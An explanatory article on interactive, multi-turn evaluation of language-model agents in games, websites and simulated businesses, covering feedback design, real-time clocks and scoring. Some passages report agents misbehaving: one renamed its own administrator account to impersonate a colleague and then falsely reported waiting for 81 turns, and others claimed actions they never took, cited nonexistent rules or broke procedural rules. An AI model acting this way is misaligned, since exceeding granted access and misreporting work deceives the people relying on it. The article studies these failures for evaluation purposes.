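# Interactive evaluation of language-model agents in games and other responsive environments

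## What makes an evaluation interactive?

In an interactive evaluation, an AI system acts, the setting changes in response, and the system has to continue from there. Researchers run these tests mostly on large language models, which produce text and, with some extra software, can play games, operate websites or manage a simulated business. The older kind of test gives the model a question and grades its answer. That still works for many purposes, but models now do jobs that take hundreds of steps, and a good grade on a single answer is poor evidence that a model can keep a long job on course.

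The word game Wordle is a small example with all the parts of an interactive evaluation. A program holds a secret five-letter word, and the player has six guesses to find it. *clembench* (Chalamalasetti, Götze et al., 2023), an early set of games for testing chat models, uses the secret word APPLE as its example. If the player guesses ALONE, the feedback is that A and E are in the right place, L belongs somewhere else, and O and N do not occur. Suppose the player then guesses AMPLE, which fits this feedback. Only the M is wrong, and the third guess, APPLE, ends the game.

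The *agent* is the language model together with its *harness*, the software that phrases the observations, keeps the memory and passes the guesses on (many papers say "scaffold"). The *environment* is the program that holds the secret word, takes in guesses and returns feedback. Seeing the board and making one guess is a *turn*, and the three turns from empty board to solved word make up an *episode*. The *trajectory* is the full record of guesses, feedback and outcome. Usage varies a little. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of work on long tasks, reserves "agent" for the model and its prompting, and counts the harness separately.

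In clembench, a program called the Game Master acts as the harness and does much of what the environment would do. In one recorded game, a Wordle variant with the clue "display", GPT-4 guessed "screen" and added that the word has five letters. The Game Master prompted it to try again, and GPT-4 guessed "panel". If a model keeps producing invalid moves, the Game Master aborts the episode. Chalamalasetti and colleagues count aborted games separately from badly played ones.

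A fixed test could measure some of the same skills by asking every model for a word that starts with A, ends with E, and has an L but no O or N. In the game, a player who opens with GRAPE learns that G and R are absent, that A and P are in the wrong positions, and that E is in the right one. The problem the player faces on the second turn therefore depends on the first guess.

### The definition and its edges

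In *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) treat any evaluation as a procedure E: X → Y that maps evidence X to judgments Y. In what they call response-centred tests, the evidence is a final answer. They call an evaluation interactive when the evidence includes trajectories produced by "consequential interaction". This means that the system works in a loop with something outside itself (tools, a website, people, other agents), what it meets next depends at least partly on what it did before, and this dependence matters to the judgment.

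The definition excludes several things that are often mistaken for interaction. A test is not interactive if an examiner asks the same ten questions in the same order whatever the model replies. Tool calls that serve only as hidden computation don't count either. If a model uses a calculator to work out a sum and submits only the result, the call changes nothing that the evaluator looks at. Nor is a model interacting when it reasons at length, criticises its own draft and starts again, because it receives nothing from outside itself. But a task with a single tool call can be interactive if the result changes what the model has to deal with next.

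The boundary between interactive and response-centred evaluation is not entirely clear. Xuan and colleagues list "task success", a check on whether the final state meets the goal, as one way to score an interactive evaluation. But they also write that an agent benchmark can remain response-centred if the evaluator judges only the final output. These statements are consistent only if a final state differs from a final output, which is probably what they intend. A solved Wordle board, for example, is a state that the agent produced through its guesses.

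Sources disagree about whether Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on real websites, is interactive. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of test environments, classes it as offline. The model sees a saved snapshot of a page and predicts the next action, and the evaluator compares the prediction with what a person did. A wrong click doesn't change what the model sees next, so the test is not interactive by the definition above. Yet Xuan and colleagues list Mind2Web among their examples of interactive tests, and *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) adapted it as one of eight environments in a suite described as interactive evaluation. Because labels vary in this way, classifying a benchmark requires checking whether the model's actions affect what it sees next.

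Fixed tests are still useful because they are cheap to run and repeatable, and their results are easy to compare across models. Xuan and colleagues want interaction only where it is part of the ability being tested. *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) places games between two established methods. The first is the fixed test set, which gives evaluators control but involves little interaction. The second is the public site where users bring their own requests and vote for the better reply, which is interactive but leaves evaluators little control. A game with set rules and starting positions provides some control and some interaction.

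### The same thing in symbols

Liu and colleagues describe an interactive test as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a piece of notation from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from reward. With Wordle as the example, its parts are:

- The **state** s is everything that is true of the environment at a given moment, here the secret word and the guesses so far.
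- The **observation** o is what the agent gets to see: the guesses and the letter feedback, without the secret word.
- The **action** a is what the agent does, here a five-letter guess.
- The **transition** P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. In Wordle the outcome is certain. In a game with dice it is not.
- The **reward** R(s, a) is a number that the environment returns, for example 1 for the guess that solves the puzzle and 0 for any other.

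"Partially observable" means that the observation o leaves out part of the state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves discs between pegs in full view, so the observation contains the whole state. In most environments the observation is incomplete, and the agent has to work from its history. Li and colleagues write the history at turn t as hₜ = (o₀, a₀, r₀, …, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, oₜ), where r is the reward. The agent's *policy*, π(aₜ | hₜ), is the probability that it takes action aₜ given that history.

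A language model can use only the history that the harness includes in its input. If the harness drops the guess ALONE from the record of a word puzzle, the model faces a harder puzzle than the one the rules describe. A quiz question is the limiting case in the same notation, with one observation, one action, one reward, and no later turn for the transition to affect.

### Why length matters

In an interactive evaluation, an early mistake can ruin every later step, whereas a wrong answer on a quiz loses only the marks for that question. In the simplest model, each step succeeds independently with probability p and any error makes the whole episode fail, so the agent gets through N steps with probability pᴺ. An agent that is 99% reliable per step would get through 100 steps about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

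In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find H, the number of steps an agent can complete with success rate s when its per-step accuracy is p: H = ln(s) / ln(p). For a 50% success rate, H is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely show on a short test, makes the achievable task ten times as long.

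Neither assumption holds up well. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and had them keep a running total as new words arrived. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, was nearly perfect on the first step, but its accuracy over the whole task fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals in a model's history, its later steps got worse. This happened in larger models too, but not in models that reason before they reply. Strictly speaking, the test is not interactive, because the words arrive whatever the model answers. A mistake changes only the model's own transcript, whereas in a real environment it would also change the state of that environment.

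Agents can offset the effect of accumulating errors by repairing them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a toy model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond repair. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. If the agent never repairs its errors, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of repair at each contaminated step, about six in ten do. With the error rate set to 1%, to match the earlier example, 46% of runs survive without repair and 85% with it. The 46% is higher than the earlier 37% because some contaminated runs have not yet failed by step 100. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but they show why two agents with the same error rate can perform very differently on long tasks.

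Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The final result records only that the agent copied no code. Only the trajectory shows where the run went wrong and that the agent altered an account it should not have altered.

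The same researchers had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of agent teams. In 72% of them, the record held evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Since the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often agents recover. Chen and colleagues leave open whether any general theory can predict reliability over long tasks. For now, pᴺ is best treated as a baseline to compare with real runs.

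### From Atari to hidden rules

Interactive evaluation is older than language models. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) gave programs a single interface to hundreds of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. A program received the screen, chose one of 18 joystick inputs and received the change in score as its reward. The researchers tuned their methods on five games and tested them on fifty others, where the performance of one method that had done reasonably well on the first five dropped sharply. They also needed a time limit, because an agent could make the tennis game last forever by never serving. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) recounts that by 2015 a learning program called Deep Q-Networks had reached human-level control in a large fraction of the games.

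Text adventures added language to the interaction. The player reads a description of a room, which rarely covers everything that matters, and types a command. *TextWorld* (2018) introduced software that could generate such games at varying levels of difficulty. Schlangen and colleagues point out that researchers still expected to train a specialist program to play them. Training took a lot of play. In the Atari experiments, for example, each trial gave the learner 5,000 practice episodes on a game before 500 test episodes. Language models that follow written instructions made this stage unnecessary because they could read the rules and start playing.

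Three suites appeared in 2023 on that basis. In May, clembench offered five cooperative word and picture games. In August, AgentBench tested 27 models in eight environments, from a Linux terminal to a card game, with typical episodes of 5 to 35 turns. In October, *SmartPlay* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) offered six games chosen to draw on nine abilities, such as planning, spatial reasoning and learning from mistakes. The better of two GPT-4 versions reached about a third of the human score in Crafter, a survival game, and one of the two matched people at choosing between two slot machines, though these results are now of historical interest only. All three suites usually gave the model a manual, a practice that later work changed.

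The hidden-rule games of 2026 give the agent no instructions, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) does not even state the goal. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a running survey, attributes this design to a limit of fixed puzzles, which test whether a system can recognise a pattern but not whether it can discover one by acting. *DiG-bench* (2026) runs text games with and without the rules supplied, which separates an agent's ability to work out the rules from its ability to act well once it knows them. In one game, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed seven of eight levels with the rules and two without. This is only one game, and a hard one that the model failed to finish either way. The Atari programs were not given rules either, but they had thousands of episodes in which to learn.

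### Kinds of environment

Li and colleagues survey eight domains, including games, graphical interfaces, online research, robots and simulated bodies, software tools, and programming. They sort games into open worlds such as Minecraft, reasoning puzzles, social deduction games in which players hide their roles, adventure quests, and strategy and management games. The decision-process notation covers all eight domains, though what each symbol stands for varies a great deal.

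| Environment | Hidden from the agent | Observation | Action | Reward or score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle (clembench) | The secret word | Feedback on each letter | A five-letter word | Higher for fewer guesses |
| Atari game (Arcade Learning Environment) | The console's memory, by default | One screen of pixels | One of 18 joystick inputs | Change in the game's score |
| Two slot machines (SmartPlay) | The odds of each machine | Past wins and losses | Choice of machine | The payout |
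| Linux terminal (AgentBench) | Files the agent has not opened | Output of the last command | A shell command | Task done or not |

The rows differ in how much one can learn from a single run. Wordle always returns the same feedback for the same guess, so luck enters only through the agent's choice of words. A slot machine can reward a bad choice, so Wu and colleagues recommend playing each game several times and averaging the results. When the environment includes another party, such as a card opponent or a simulated customer, the transition P and the agent's score also depend on what that party does.

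## How is the feedback loop between agent and environment built?

Suppose a program picks a number from 1 to 100 and an agent has to find it. Even for this small game, the designer must decide what to tell the agent beforehand, how to handle a guess of 150, and how many guesses to allow. The most important decision here is what the program returns after a wrong guess.

If the program replies only "right" or "wrong", each wrong guess eliminates one number. An agent that never repeats a guess is equally likely to succeed on any guess from the first to the hundredth, so it needs (1 + 2 + … + 100) / 100 = 50.5 guesses on average. No order of guessing does better. An agent that forgets what it has tried can do worse, and one that guesses at random with no memory needs 100 guesses on average. This version of the game therefore tests very little besides record-keeping.

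If the program replies "higher" or "lower", a guess in the middle removes about half of the remaining numbers. With k guesses an agent can cover 2ᵏ − 1 numbers, which is 63 for six guesses and 127 for seven. It therefore never needs more than seven guesses to find a number from 1 to 100, and it needs 5.8 on average. Strategy matters in this version, because an agent that counts up from 1 still needs 50.5 guesses on average. If the program replies "12 too low", any agent that can add finishes by its second guess, so the game tests arithmetic. All three versions have the same number, range and goal, but they test different things because their feedback gives the agent different amounts of information.

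### From the instructions to the last turn

Each turn starts with an observation, which can present the same state as pixels, a grid of symbols or a written description. *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a suite of 12 commercial video games, compared text with screenshots. In the farming game Stardew Valley, GPT-4o scored 81.4 out of 100 from a text description, 0 from screenshots alone and 41.9 from both together. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 53.6, 0 and 49.8 on the same three inputs. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the gap is out of date. But a text description always leaves the agent less to do, because whoever writes it has already picked out the objects that matter. In Orak's version of Super Mario, for example, the model reads the coordinates and sizes of obstacles and enemies, so it doesn't have to find them on a screen.

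Designers also decide how much of the state to show the agent. In one of the two games in *EvoEmpirBench* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent walks through a 9×9 maze and sees new tiles only as it explores. It has to remember where it has been, which a full map would make unnecessary.

Actions can be coarse or fine. In Orak's Mario game, Mario runs to the right automatically, and the model chooses only how high he jumps. In Minecraft, the model writes short programs, each of which may carry out many movements. In Pokémon Red, it can press buttons or call ready-made tools. Coarse actions let the agent play a game in fewer turns and without controlling every small movement, so a count of turns means little unless we know what one turn can do.

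Environments also differ in how they handle actions that the rules don't allow or the program cannot read. Clembench, as described earlier, prompts the model again and eventually aborts the game. *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lets a poker agent retry once and folds its hand if that fails. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats an invalid reply as a decision to wait. Zhao and colleagues report the share of valid calls as a separate score, which in their block-matching game was 45% for DeepSeek-V3 and 5% for the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Reporting it separately seems the most informative choice, since the final result of a poker game doesn't show whether the agent folded because it judged its cards to be weak or because its reply was invalid.

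The harness largely determines what the agent remembers from one turn to the next, and the designer decides when the run stops. The hardest levels of the block-matching game allow 10 to 13 moves, while Tang and colleagues stop most unfinished tasks after a certain amount of game time, such as five minutes. Yue and colleagues include a trust game, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or betray each other, and end it at random. If the game continues after each round with probability δ, it lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, and players can't save a betrayal for the last round because they don't know which round that will be.

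### A game with no stated goal

A model that plays *ARC-AGI-3* gets five sentences of instructions. It learns that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. It must reply with an exact action, the last action in its reply takes effect, and the whole reply carries over to the next turn. The instructions don't specify what counts as winning. The games contain no words, digits or familiar symbols, and the developers keep the games' informal names private because a name could give away the goal.

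Each turn, the model receives a frame, a 64×64 grid in which every cell has one of 16 colours. If something moves across the screen between turns, the model receives a series of frames. It then chooses one action from at most seven kinds: five keys, an undo that restores the previous state, and a click on a cell. The developers kept the list short so that most of the difficulty would lie in the game's logic and not in the controls. In games that allow clicks, however, the model can click on any of 4,096 cells.

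Nothing in the game changes until the model acts, because the developers wanted to test reasoning rather than reflexes. The score depends on the number of actions, as the next section explains. Only actions sent to the environment count, so a model can reason for any length of time before acting. An undo action helps with exploration by letting the agent try something and take it back.

After each action, the agent receives the next frame as feedback. It can see whether the action changed anything, but the clearest sign of progress is the end of a level. The first level of each game is made easy so that players can discover the basic controls. In a preview competition in the summer of 2025, the winning program used this limited feedback to train a small neural network to predict which actions would change the frame. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%.

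A model gets five times as many actions per level as the median person needed, so if that person took 20 actions, the run stops after 100. This limit is mostly meant to control cost, because a full evaluation of one expensive model can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The frames are also so large that a plain record of past frames soon fills a model's context window, and several research teams have built harnesses to deal with this.

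### Asking questions about a hidden state

*Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, May 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. In its benchmark, the agent knows the rules and the goal, and only the state is hidden. In the simplest example, again a number game, the program picks a number from 1 to 4, and the agent may ask whether it is odd, whether it is greater than some value, or whether it equals a particular number. Asking "Is it odd?" and "Is it greater than 2?" always identifies the number, while asking about one number at a time can take three questions.

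An episode begins when the program sets up a hidden state and sends the agent the rules. On each turn the agent sends either a query or a final answer, written between fixed tags. The program answers a query and adds the exchange to the history. A final answer ends the episode whether it is right or wrong, so the agent has to judge when it knows enough to answer. The episode also ends if the agent runs out of turns or sends a message the program cannot parse.

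The benchmark contains 474 such games. The hidden state is a set, a sequence, a tree or a graph, and the agent has to deduce a consequence, infer a rule from examples or find the most likely cause of an outcome. Each game has five difficulty levels with increasingly large search spaces, for 2,370 instances in total. Language models drafted over 2,000 candidate games, and the researchers removed those that GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 solved more than 90% or less than 10% of the time, so the difficulty is relative to those models.

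Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 74.2% of the instances and Claude 4.5 solved 73.6%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 6.8 turns per solved game while Claude 4.5 averaged 12.9. The researchers then disturbed the loop in several ways. The table shows the percentage of instances four models solved under each condition.

| Condition | Qwen3-max | DeepSeek 3.2 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 43.7 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 74.2 |
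| Record of another game left in the history | 44.4 | 45.8 | 49.7 | 77.5 |
| Irrelevant text in rules and replies | 40.3 | 44.2 | 42.8 | 70.3 |
| One false reply, corrected a turn later | 36.0 | 40.2 | 36.7 | 57.6 |
| Answers to all possible queries supplied | 46.3 | 42.5 | 54.8 | 70.8 |
| Only the answers that the model chose to keep | 33.0 | 18.2 | 37.9 | 48.9 |

Leftover history did not hurt performance. Irrelevant text hurt it slightly, as did retelling an abstract game as a story, such as one in which the nodes of a graph become patients who infect each other. The retelling lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance by 3 to 7 percentage points, depending on the level, but Qwen3-max improved slightly on the two hardest levels.

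The false reply hurt performance much more. The program answers the agent's second query incorrectly, then corrects itself on the next turn. The agent ends up with the same information as before, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro lost almost 17 points. Episodes rarely hit the turn limit, so a shortage of turns probably doesn't explain the drop. The models seem to have trouble dropping the conclusions they drew from the false reply.

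The last two rows come from a different procedure. Fan and colleagues gave each model the answers to every possible query, then asked it which of them it could do without. The models discarded 62% to 83% of the evidence, and their scores fell sharply when they had to solve the game with what they had kept. More surprisingly, the row before those two shows that GPT-5.4 gained less than six points when it was given every answer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost three. If choosing good questions were the main difficulty, both models should have done far better. A long list of answers may make the useful ones harder to find, but these games seem to test the use of evidence more than the search for it, which is a problem for a benchmark of "active evidence acquisition".

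The strict formatting rule also affects the results. The researchers count 316 episodes in which Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the required format, against 122 for GPT-5.4. If these counts cover all 2,370 undisturbed instances, about half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures were format errors. A harness that allowed one retry might have given it a much clearer lead.

### Questions on a budget

Yue and colleagues, in a paper from March 2026, make the limit on interaction part of the definition. A model with policy π talks to a judge who knows the solution y\*, and eventually submits an answer ŷ. The best policy is the one that achieves

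max E[1{ŷ = y\*}]  subject to  Σ c(aₜ) ≤ B.

The term 1{ŷ = y\*} is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, so its expected value E is the probability of a correct answer. Each action aₜ has a cost c(aₜ), and the total cost cannot exceed the budget B. In games against other players, where there is no solution to find, the model instead maximises its expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ rₜ]. The factor γ is at most 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

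The formula is easiest to see in their situation puzzles. The player reads a short, puzzling story and has 20 rounds to find the explanation behind it. Each question or attempted answer uses up one round. The judge, also a language model, replies "yes", "no", "both" or "irrelevant" to a question. A wrong attempt doesn't end the episode, so the penalty for guessing wrong is much smaller than in the games of Fan and colleagues.

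Six models tried to explain the 46 puzzles from the story alone, and none solved any, which shows that they could not rely on prior exposure to the puzzles. With 20 rounds, Gemini 3 Flash solved 14 puzzles (30.4%), GPT-5 mini 8 (17.4%) and Qwen3-max 2 (4.3%). More rounds helped mainly the models that were already good at asking questions. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 17.4% with five rounds to 30.4% with 20, while Qwen3-max and Kimi K2 hardly improved.

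For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used 52 hard problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. The player can ask the judge whether an intermediate claim is true. Grok 4.1 Fast solved 76.9% of the problems and Kimi K2 solved 34.6%. When the models spent about the same number of tokens (the word fragments they read and write) on independent attempts, their scores were roughly 20% to 50% lower. The judge holds a worked solution, and each "yes" or "no" passes on some information from it that a model working alone never receives. The gap therefore combines the player's skill in using feedback with the value of the feedback, so it doesn't quite support the researchers' conclusion that repeated attempts underestimate what a model can do. Grok 4.1 Fast was also the judge in the main experiment, and the test with other judges covered only three other players.

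The judge mattered even more when the task was to reproduce a web page. Each round, the player wrote a version of the page and asked the judge one yes/no question about the target. Twenty rounds raised Grok 4.1 Fast's score from 53.2 points to 57.1 and Kimi K2's from 48.9 to 49.0. Replacing the judge, which also described the target page and gave the marks, cut Grok 4.1 Fast's score from 57.2 to 31.3. The ranking of the players stayed the same, so players can still be compared within one setup, but the absolute scores are not very informative.

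In poker, Gemini 3 Flash won an average of 31.8 chips per hand, Grok 4.1 Fast won 27.9 and GPT-5 mini won 22.2. The standard deviations across the ten tables range from 42 to 71 chips, so this order could easily be due to luck. In the trust game, Qwen3-max, the weakest puzzle solver, came first with 1.87 points per round. Only Qwen3-max and GPT-5 mini scored higher than both simple rules used for comparison, one of which copies the opponent's last move. It would be hard to derive a single measure of "interactive ability" from these results.

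### When the evaluator gives hints

When a judge only answers questions, the agent has to find out for itself what is wrong. Some tests also offer help. *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks* (Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues, 2026) starts from DevAI, a set of 55 programming tasks with 365 requirements in total, and adds a reference solution for each task. One task is to write a program that loads a collection of tweets, cleans the text, turns the words into numerical vectors, trains a classifier and saves its accuracy to a file.

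These steps depend on each other, and the score takes account of that. For a task with m requirements it is

S = (1/m) Σ g(rⱼ) · I[the solution meets every prerequisite of rⱼ],

where g(rⱼ) is 1 if the solution meets requirement rⱼ and 0 otherwise, and I is 1 if the condition in brackets holds. A trained classifier earns nothing if the program failed to load the right tweets.

After the first attempt, a second model acts as an interviewer. It receives the program's output, any errors and the reference solution, and writes hints about the requirements the program fails. The tested model revises its program, and the cycle repeats until the interviewer finds nothing more to correct or the rounds run out. With GPT-4.1 mini as the interviewer, the average percentage of requirements passed changed as follows.

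| Model | First attempt | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.8 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.0 | 45.6 |
| o3-mini | 55.8 | 56.7 |
| o4-mini | 50.6 | 58.9 |

Rontogiannis and colleagues report that models can recover from failures in one-shot tests when given targeted feedback, but their averages show this only for GPT-4o mini and o4-mini. The score of o3-mini barely changed, and two models got worse. GPT-3.5 often failed to rewrite the complete program after a hint, which the researchers attribute to its short input and weak instruction-following. The decline of GPT-4.1 mini is harder to explain, especially since the interviewer was the same model. These models are now old, so the test design is more interesting than the ranking. o4-mini started behind GPT-4.1 mini and finished 13 points ahead, and the one-shot test would not have shown this difference in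 how they respond to correction.

The second score may reflect the hints as well as the agent's ability. One hint to o3-mini named the function to call, the dataset to load and the exact configuration to use. A model that copies these three names into its program will probably pass the requirement. This shows that it can follow instructions, which is useful, but not that it can find its own mistakes. The models made their largest gains on requirements about datasets and software environments, where the only problem is often a missing name. Experts rated the quality of a sample of 100 hints at 4.32 out of 5, but a hint that gives away the answer may also be rated highly. With the weaker GPT-4o mini as the interviewer, most models gained only marginally.

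The guided score therefore reflects both the agent and its interviewer, and the table doesn't separate their contributions. A third condition with the same number of revisions but no hints would show how much the models gain from trying again. It would also help to start with the mildest hint, such as which requirement failed, and record how much more help each agent needed. The researchers warn that overly specific hints can reveal solutions.

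### When the clock keeps running

In the loops described so far, the environment doesn't change until the model replies. Many video games keep running, so evaluators have to decide whether to pause them for each reply. This choice can reverse a ranking. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same test tasks both ways in six games, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. GPT-6.1 Sol beat Jev, a fast model that only picks from a list of options, in five of the six games when they were paused, but when they kept running, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per reply, and Jev about half a second. The previous command stays in force until a reply arrives, so Mario keeps running towards the enemy while the model is still working out when to jump.

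The delay that matters is the time from the observation until the action takes effect, which Pan and colleagues call "action age". It can be longer than the model's response time because a game may accept new commands only at fixed intervals. In one game of Snake, a left turn was safe when the model saw the board, but the model took 0.82 seconds to reply and the snake moved every 0.67 seconds. The snake had moved one square further by the time it turned, and the turn killed it.

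A reply can be slow because the model generates too many tokens or because the hardware is slow, and only the first is a property of the model. Tang and colleagues separate the two causes with three clocks. The wall clock runs the environment in real time. The paused clock stops the environment during each reply. The token clock advances the environment by Δt = n/κ seconds when the model generates n tokens before acting. They set κ to 64 tokens per second, so a 640-token reply advances the environment by ten seconds on any hardware.

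The 50 tasks, published in October 2026, include imitation websites, where the agent may have to win an auction before it closes, and games such as Snake. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks on the paused clock, 30% on the token clock and 14% on the wall clock. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 70%, 34% and 24%. Most of the drop between the paused clock and the wall clock therefore also appears on the token clock, which server speed does not affect, although the size of the drop there depends on the chosen value of κ.

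More reasoning helped all six models in this comparison when the clock was paused. GPT-5.6 Sol's score, for instance, rose from 42% to 58%. On the wall clock, more reasoning lowered its score from 16% to 8%. On the token clock, more reasoning lowered Claude Opus 5's score from 44% to 30% but raised Kimi K3's from 24% to 36%. In a board game with a limit of ten seconds per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted the limit and then spent 12.5 seconds repeatedly checking coordinates.

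The best of the 12 models that Tang and colleagues ran on the wall clock had an overall success rate of 44%. People did better than the best agent in the games (72% against 32%) but worse on the websites (7% against 52%). The researchers suggest that people needed time to understand unfamiliar instructions, which the agents read quickly. A live clock can therefore put either people or agents at a disadvantage, depending on whether a task requires fast reading or fast reactions.

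Some setups fall between paused and live. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) can slow the same small game down by any chosen factor, which shows how performance changes with the time available. *OmniGameArena* (2026) pauses the game during each reply, then runs it forward by the model's measured thinking time before applying the action. The evaluators had to leave out models whose thinking time they couldn't measure separately from network delays and queues.

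How well a live score measures decision-making also depends on the game. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) found that in the fighting game Street Fighter, agents with a 20% shorter response time consistently beat slower ones, and small models did well if they were quick enough. Speed was not enough in Pan and colleagues' games, where no model averaged above 17 points even though several replied in under half a second. An agent in such a game has to judge how long to think, and a paused game cannot test this because no game time passes while the agent thinks. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) trained a small model to make that judgment. The model's play held up as time pressure increased, while the comparison systems got worse, but the experiment covered only simple two-dimensional games and measured time in tokens.

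## How are many steps turned into a score?

The simplest score is the *success rate*, the share of episodes in which the agent reached its goal. It is easy to understand and often easy to check. But it reduces each episode, however long, to a yes or no, so it leaves out how far the agent got in failed episodes and what it did along the way in successful ones.

When a test is hard, most runs fail, and weak models become difficult to tell apart. *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on household chores, games, websites and software tools. Llama2-13b completed 2.1% of the tasks and Mistral-7b completed 3.9%. With credit for partly finished tasks, they scored 18.9% and 24.6%. Both models are obsolete, but the same problem arises whenever a new test is too hard for current models.

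Successful runs can hide problems too. In τ-bench, an agent is given company rules and helps simulated customers of an airline or an online shop. It can cite a rule that doesn't exist, or claim to have done something it never did, and still pass if the final records are correct. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls this a "corrupt success" and classifies 27% to 78% of the reported successes of three models this way. The exact figures are uncertain because GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three models, although the researchers also reviewed 131 cases by hand.

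How much this matters depends on the violation. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports on 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned a perfect score on τ², a later version of the test. In 48 of them, the agent broke at least one procedural rule. The most common violation in that model's runs was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. In another case, the agent correctly added $248 and $259 itself when the rules required a calculator. Giving a customer false information is much worse, but a simple count of violations gives them all equal weight.

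An agent's final reply is weaker evidence of success than the final state of the environment, because the agent can report work that it did incorrectly or never did. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test on simulated business software, compared grading only the reply with also checking the agent's actions and the resulting records. Grades based only on the reply were 10.5 to 11 points higher for the four systems compared.

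### Milestones and progress rates

One way to learn more from failed runs is to divide the task into milestones. For the task "clean an egg and put it in the microwave", Ma and colleagues list four: open the fridge, take the egg, clean it in the sink, and put it in the microwave. An agent that takes the egg and then wanders around until its turns run out gets 0.5 for progress and 0 for success. With K milestones g₁ to g_K, the progress rate at turn t is

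rₜ = max over i ≤ t of (1/K) Σ f(sᵢ, gₖ),

where f(sᵢ, gₖ) is 1 if the state at turn i satisfies milestone k and 0 if it doesn't. The maximum means that the agent keeps the best value it has reached, even if it later undoes its own work. For tasks such as filling in a spreadsheet, the researchers instead measure how closely the current table matches the finished one.

To check the measure, four people rated the progress of 60 runs for each of eight tasks. The correlation between their ratings and the automatic score was above 0.95 on every task. However, the raters had helped write the paper, so they probably shared its idea of progress. The researchers also had to edit about 5% of the problems so that each had a single sequence of milestones, which is hard to arrange in games with many possible routes.

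*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tries to solve this by counting only checkpoints that a player must pass to finish. The benchmark consists of 25 text adventures that Infocom published in the 1980s, some of which take people more than 30 hours. An agent plays each game for up to 500 steps. Its progress in a game is the highest percentage of checkpoints it has completed at any point, and its overall score is the average across the 25 games.

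If milestones lie on optional branches, the score depends partly on which branch the agent takes. *Evaluating LLMs Playing Text Adventures*, on the blog Entropic Thoughts, describes a small test like this. In one game, *9:05*, the agent has 40 turns to collect achievements such as answering the phone, taking a shower and unlocking the car. Some of the other games branch so early that no run can collect everything, and an agent that wanders into a branch with many achievements scores higher. The author therefore tries to give each branch about the same number of achievements, and uses the results only to compare models. A score of 40% on such a test doesn't mean the agent got 40% of the way through the game.

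*FlashAdventure* (2025), a set of 34 browser games, shows how much work milestones can take. Three researchers read the walkthroughs and dropped any milestone they couldn't agree on, which left between 4 and 12 in each of 27 games. When an agent's run ends, a second agent takes over the game and checks what the first one achieved, for instance by opening a notebook to see how many suspects it found. This judge agreed with human judges in 94% of 300 cases. It usually checks the milestones in order and stops at the first one that is missing. If there are six milestones and the agent has completed 1, 2, 4 and 5, its progress score is 2/6, whereas counting all completed milestones would give 4/6.

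The milestones are also far apart. People needed 1,142 steps on average to finish one of these games, and games with milestones have 6.7 on average, so an agent can play for well over a hundred steps without any change in its score. The paper gives 1,000 steps as an example of a limit for agents, which is fewer than people needed on average to finish.

### Using the game's own points

Many games already keep score, which saves evaluators the work of defining milestones. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) uses such points with some adjustments. In Candy Crush, the score is the number of candies the agent clears in 50 moves. In the number puzzle 2048, where players merge matching tiles, it is

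10 × log₂(total value of merged tiles).

With the logarithm, each doubling of the total adds 10 points, so one very long game can't swamp the others.

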